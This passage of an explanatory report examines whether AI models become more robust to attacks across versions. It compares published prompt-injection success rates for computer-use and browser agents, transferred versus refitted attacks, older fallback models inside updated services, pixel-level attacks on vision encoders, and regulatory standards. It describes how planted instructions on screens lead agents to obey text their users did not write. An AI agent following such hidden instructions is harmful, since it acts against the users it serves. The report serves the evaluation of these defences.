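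Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives more detail about attacks on the model while it operates a computer. Its other vision tests measure abilities such as reading charts.

Google DeepMind described a procedure closer to the one above in its 2025 report on defending Gemini against hidden instructions. It continuously runs adaptive attacks on past, current and future versions of Gemini. This work compares versions, but it doesn't cover image input because the hidden instructions are in text, such as emails.

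For models that only process images, the developer's research paper usually takes the place of a system card. Meta's papers on Segment Anything 3 (SAM 3) and DINOv3 both compare the new model with its predecessor, but on accuracy and ordinary disturbances:

| Model | Pixel-level attack | Nearest test of the image input | Tester | Fitted to the new version? | Earlier version in the same test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
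| GPT-4V | None | Harmful requests as screenshots | OpenAI | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | None in the vision tests | Harmful requests with text and pictures | OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | None listed | Instructions hidden on screens | Anthropic and Gray Swan | Attacks built on earlier models | Yes |
| SAM 3 | None | Requests to find objects that are absent | Meta | No | Only on accuracy |
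| DINOv3 | None | Noise, weather and difficult photographs | Meta | No | Yes |

One of DINOv3's test sets, ImageNet-A, doesn't measure resistance to attack, although the A stands for "adversarial". It contains unaltered photographs that an older network, ResNet-50, misclassified.

Long and colleagues, working outside Meta, ran pixel-level attacks on SAM and SAM 2 with 20 steps per picture, so the amount of computing needed can't be the main reason Meta left such attacks out of its tests of SAM 3 and DINOv3. White-box attacks on the vision encoders of GPT and Claude would be more work for their developers, but would also let them answer a question that outsiders can't. OpenAI, for example, could run PGD on the encoders of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra to find out whether the newer one is more robust or merely unfamiliar to attackers.

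### Instructions hidden on screens

Developers have better evidence on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The attack can come through an image if the agent sees that material in a screenshot. It still differs from an adversarial example, because the model usually reads the words correctly but wrongly follows them.

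Anthropic reports two tests of this kind. In the first, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker called Shade on 14 computer tasks, with 200 attempts at each. In the second, models worked in a web browser in 110 test environments and met the attacks in screenshots or in the text of the page, with 10 attempts at each. These are the success rates with reasoning turned on and without the extra filters that Anthropic uses against prompt injection:

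| Model | Computer use, per attempt | Computer tasks broken | Browser, per attempt | Browser environments broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on both tests. In the test where the success rate fell from 2.50% to 0.07%, successful attempts fell from 70 to 2, but the number of tasks with a successful attempt fell only from six to two. Both models faced the same 14 tasks, and a paired statistical test gives a 12.5% to 29% probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large, depending on how many tasks both models failed. The improvement is likely but not certain.

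The newest model isn't the most robust on every test. Sonnet 5, an earlier and smaller model than Fable 5.1, was the most robust in the browser by a wide margin. It did much worse than Fable 5.1 on the computer tasks, so a model's robustness on one test can't be inferred from its robustness on the other.

Turning reasoning on or off made as much difference as a new version. Attackers' success rate against Opus 5 was 0.18% with reasoning and 3.57% without it, and the latter was higher than the rate against Fable 5 with reasoning. Anthropic also discloses that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier results. The default setting had changed, so runs marked "without thinking" had used reasoning. Comparing those results with correctly labelled ones could falsely suggest a regression.

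None of these attacks was fully fitted to Fable 5.1. Anthropic's testers developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to the newer models. In a related coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the latest ones, and Anthropic describes the computer-use test as similar. These tests are therefore closer to transferred attacks with many attempts than to the refitted attack in the seventh step above. An attacker trained on Fable 5.1 itself might well do better.

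The coding test gives an idea of how much a stronger attacker can change the results, although its instructions are in text. When Gray Swan trained a stronger version of the Shade attacker, the attack success rate rose from 9.26% to 56.87% on Fable 5.1 and from 2.68% to 90.93% on Opus 5. Opus 5 had looked more robust than Fable 5.1 against the old attacker, but it looked less robust against the new one. The reversal is visible only because Gray Swan also ran the stronger attacker on the older models.

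### An old model inside a new one

When a filter detects potentially dangerous content about hacking or biology, an older Claude model answers instead of Fable 5.1. This happened in 16% of the browser attempts, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when an older model answered, and about 0.9% of the time (8 of roughly 920 attempts) when Fable 5.1 answered.

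The two rates don't measure the models' relative robustness, because the filter didn't choose the attempts at random. But they show that a service can keep an old model's weakness after an update. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack on the Fable 5.1 service came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to one.

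Anthropic is right to test the complete service, since that is what people use. But testers also need Fable 5.1's results without the replacement to learn whether the model improved. The same applies to a car whose new camera model sends images of some signs to an older program.

With all of Anthropic's browser protections on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. One attack succeeded against Fable 5, and it also went through an older model.

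### When the test changes between cards

VentureBeat reported that the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also included a test with a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two rates match 11 and 8 tasks out of 14, so Anthropic may have used the same number of tasks as in the Fable 5.1 test, and possibly the same tasks. If so, the number of tasks on which attacks succeeded without safeguards fell from 11 to 2 in seven months. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the attacker may have changed between the tests.

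A second example shows how changing a test can make comparisons misleading. Gray Swan also runs a benchmark built from attacks that people submitted in public contests, covering coding, other software tools and computer use. According to The Decoder, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.8% on Fable 5 and 2.0% on Opus 5. The later card for Fable 5.1 gives higher figures for Fable 5 and Opus 5, 6.5% and 4.8%, because Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark, and Anthropic now included the answers of the older models that take over some requests. Comparing the old figure for Opus 4.8 with the new figure for Fable 5 would suggest a slight regression, but on the original test the attack success rate fell by about half between those two models.

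On the enlarged benchmark, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts. Most of the successful attacks were in computer use, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero with other tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison, at 9.2%.

OpenAI reports a similar improvement against attacks from the same source, with the success rate within 15 attempts again falling, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had safeguards switched on in that test, so the result reflects the safeguards as well as the model. Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the contests, noting that they do worse on the benchmark because people tailored their attacks to them. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the targets, that accounts for part of its higher rate.

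The newer model also did better in OpenAI's own automated test. It resisted an average of 99.79% of hidden instructions, up from 96.23%, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker and used automated attacks from the same project in this test. In a separate set of text attacks, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. That is better evidence that the robustness extends to unfamiliar attacks, and a similar split would be useful for images. OpenAI also reruns old attacks as regression tests.

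Other Claude releases mostly show gains in this area. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. Results for Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, were more mixed. Anthropic reported that it fell between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests but had the best result up to then on Gray Swan's benchmark.

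Anthropic published two documents on the same day that describe Opus 5.5's resistance to prompt injection differently, and the system card is the safer guide. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant than Opus 5. The *System Card* (2026) describes the results as similar or better, and adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

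In text-based tests in 2026, robustness both rose and fell between releases. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) measured attack success rates of 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3% for Gemma 1 to 4, with only three runs per model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) measured rates of 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, but used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1.

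Progress against hidden instructions probably comes from training models not to obey text that their users didn't write. There is no obvious reason why this training would make a vision encoder less sensitive to small pixel changes. Recent Claude models do well on Gray Swan's benchmark, yet M-Attack still fooled Claude Sonnet 5.5 most of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the new models' improvements, but this refers to what the models can do with ordinary pictures.

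### Public programmes and standards

The US defence research agency DARPA has funded many of the tools that developers would need for this testing. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which began in 2019, supported defences against adversarial examples and a test platform called Armory. Armory lets a tester run the same attacks on different models under the same conditions. Developers can therefore use it to repeat a test after updating a model, though GARD did not require them to.

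A newer programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is closer to the road tests of commercial cars. DARPA wants it to produce a team that can attack complete military systems in realistic conditions, combining altered inputs with physical, electronic and computer attacks. Unlike a one-off study, a standing team could retest a system after each update. However, SABER covers military systems and doesn't require anything of commercial developers.

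NIST's guide AI 100-2, revised in 2025, gives developers a common vocabulary and classifies attacks much as Carlini and colleagues do. It stresses that defences need testing against strong adaptive attacks, which implies that reusing adversarial images from earlier tests isn't enough. The guide is voluntary and doesn't set a pass mark or a deadline for retesting after an update.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029 deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which can produce certificates of robustness. It covers robustness checks at several stages of a system's life, including after the system enters service. The standard is also voluntary, and a company can follow it without publishing a comparison between versions.

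### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and control attacks, including adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify a perturbation budget, an attack to test against or a maximum attack success rate.

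Article 43 requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Replacing a vision encoder could qualify. A routine retraining that the provider had described in advance might not, even though Angioni and colleagues found that every update they examined lost robustness on some images. In that case, Article 15 still requires the system to stay robust, but the provider has more freedom in how to check this.

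None of this binds providers of high-risk systems yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed their duties, The National Law Review reported that month. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as identifying people at a distance, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

Even then, Article 15 won't cover much of what outside researchers have tested. Cars have their own approval rules, so the article doesn't apply to them directly. The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes software that only confirms a person's claimed identity, which is the kind of check that morphed passport photographs are used to fool. A separate article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but they can meet this requirement with the kinds of test already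 in their system cards.
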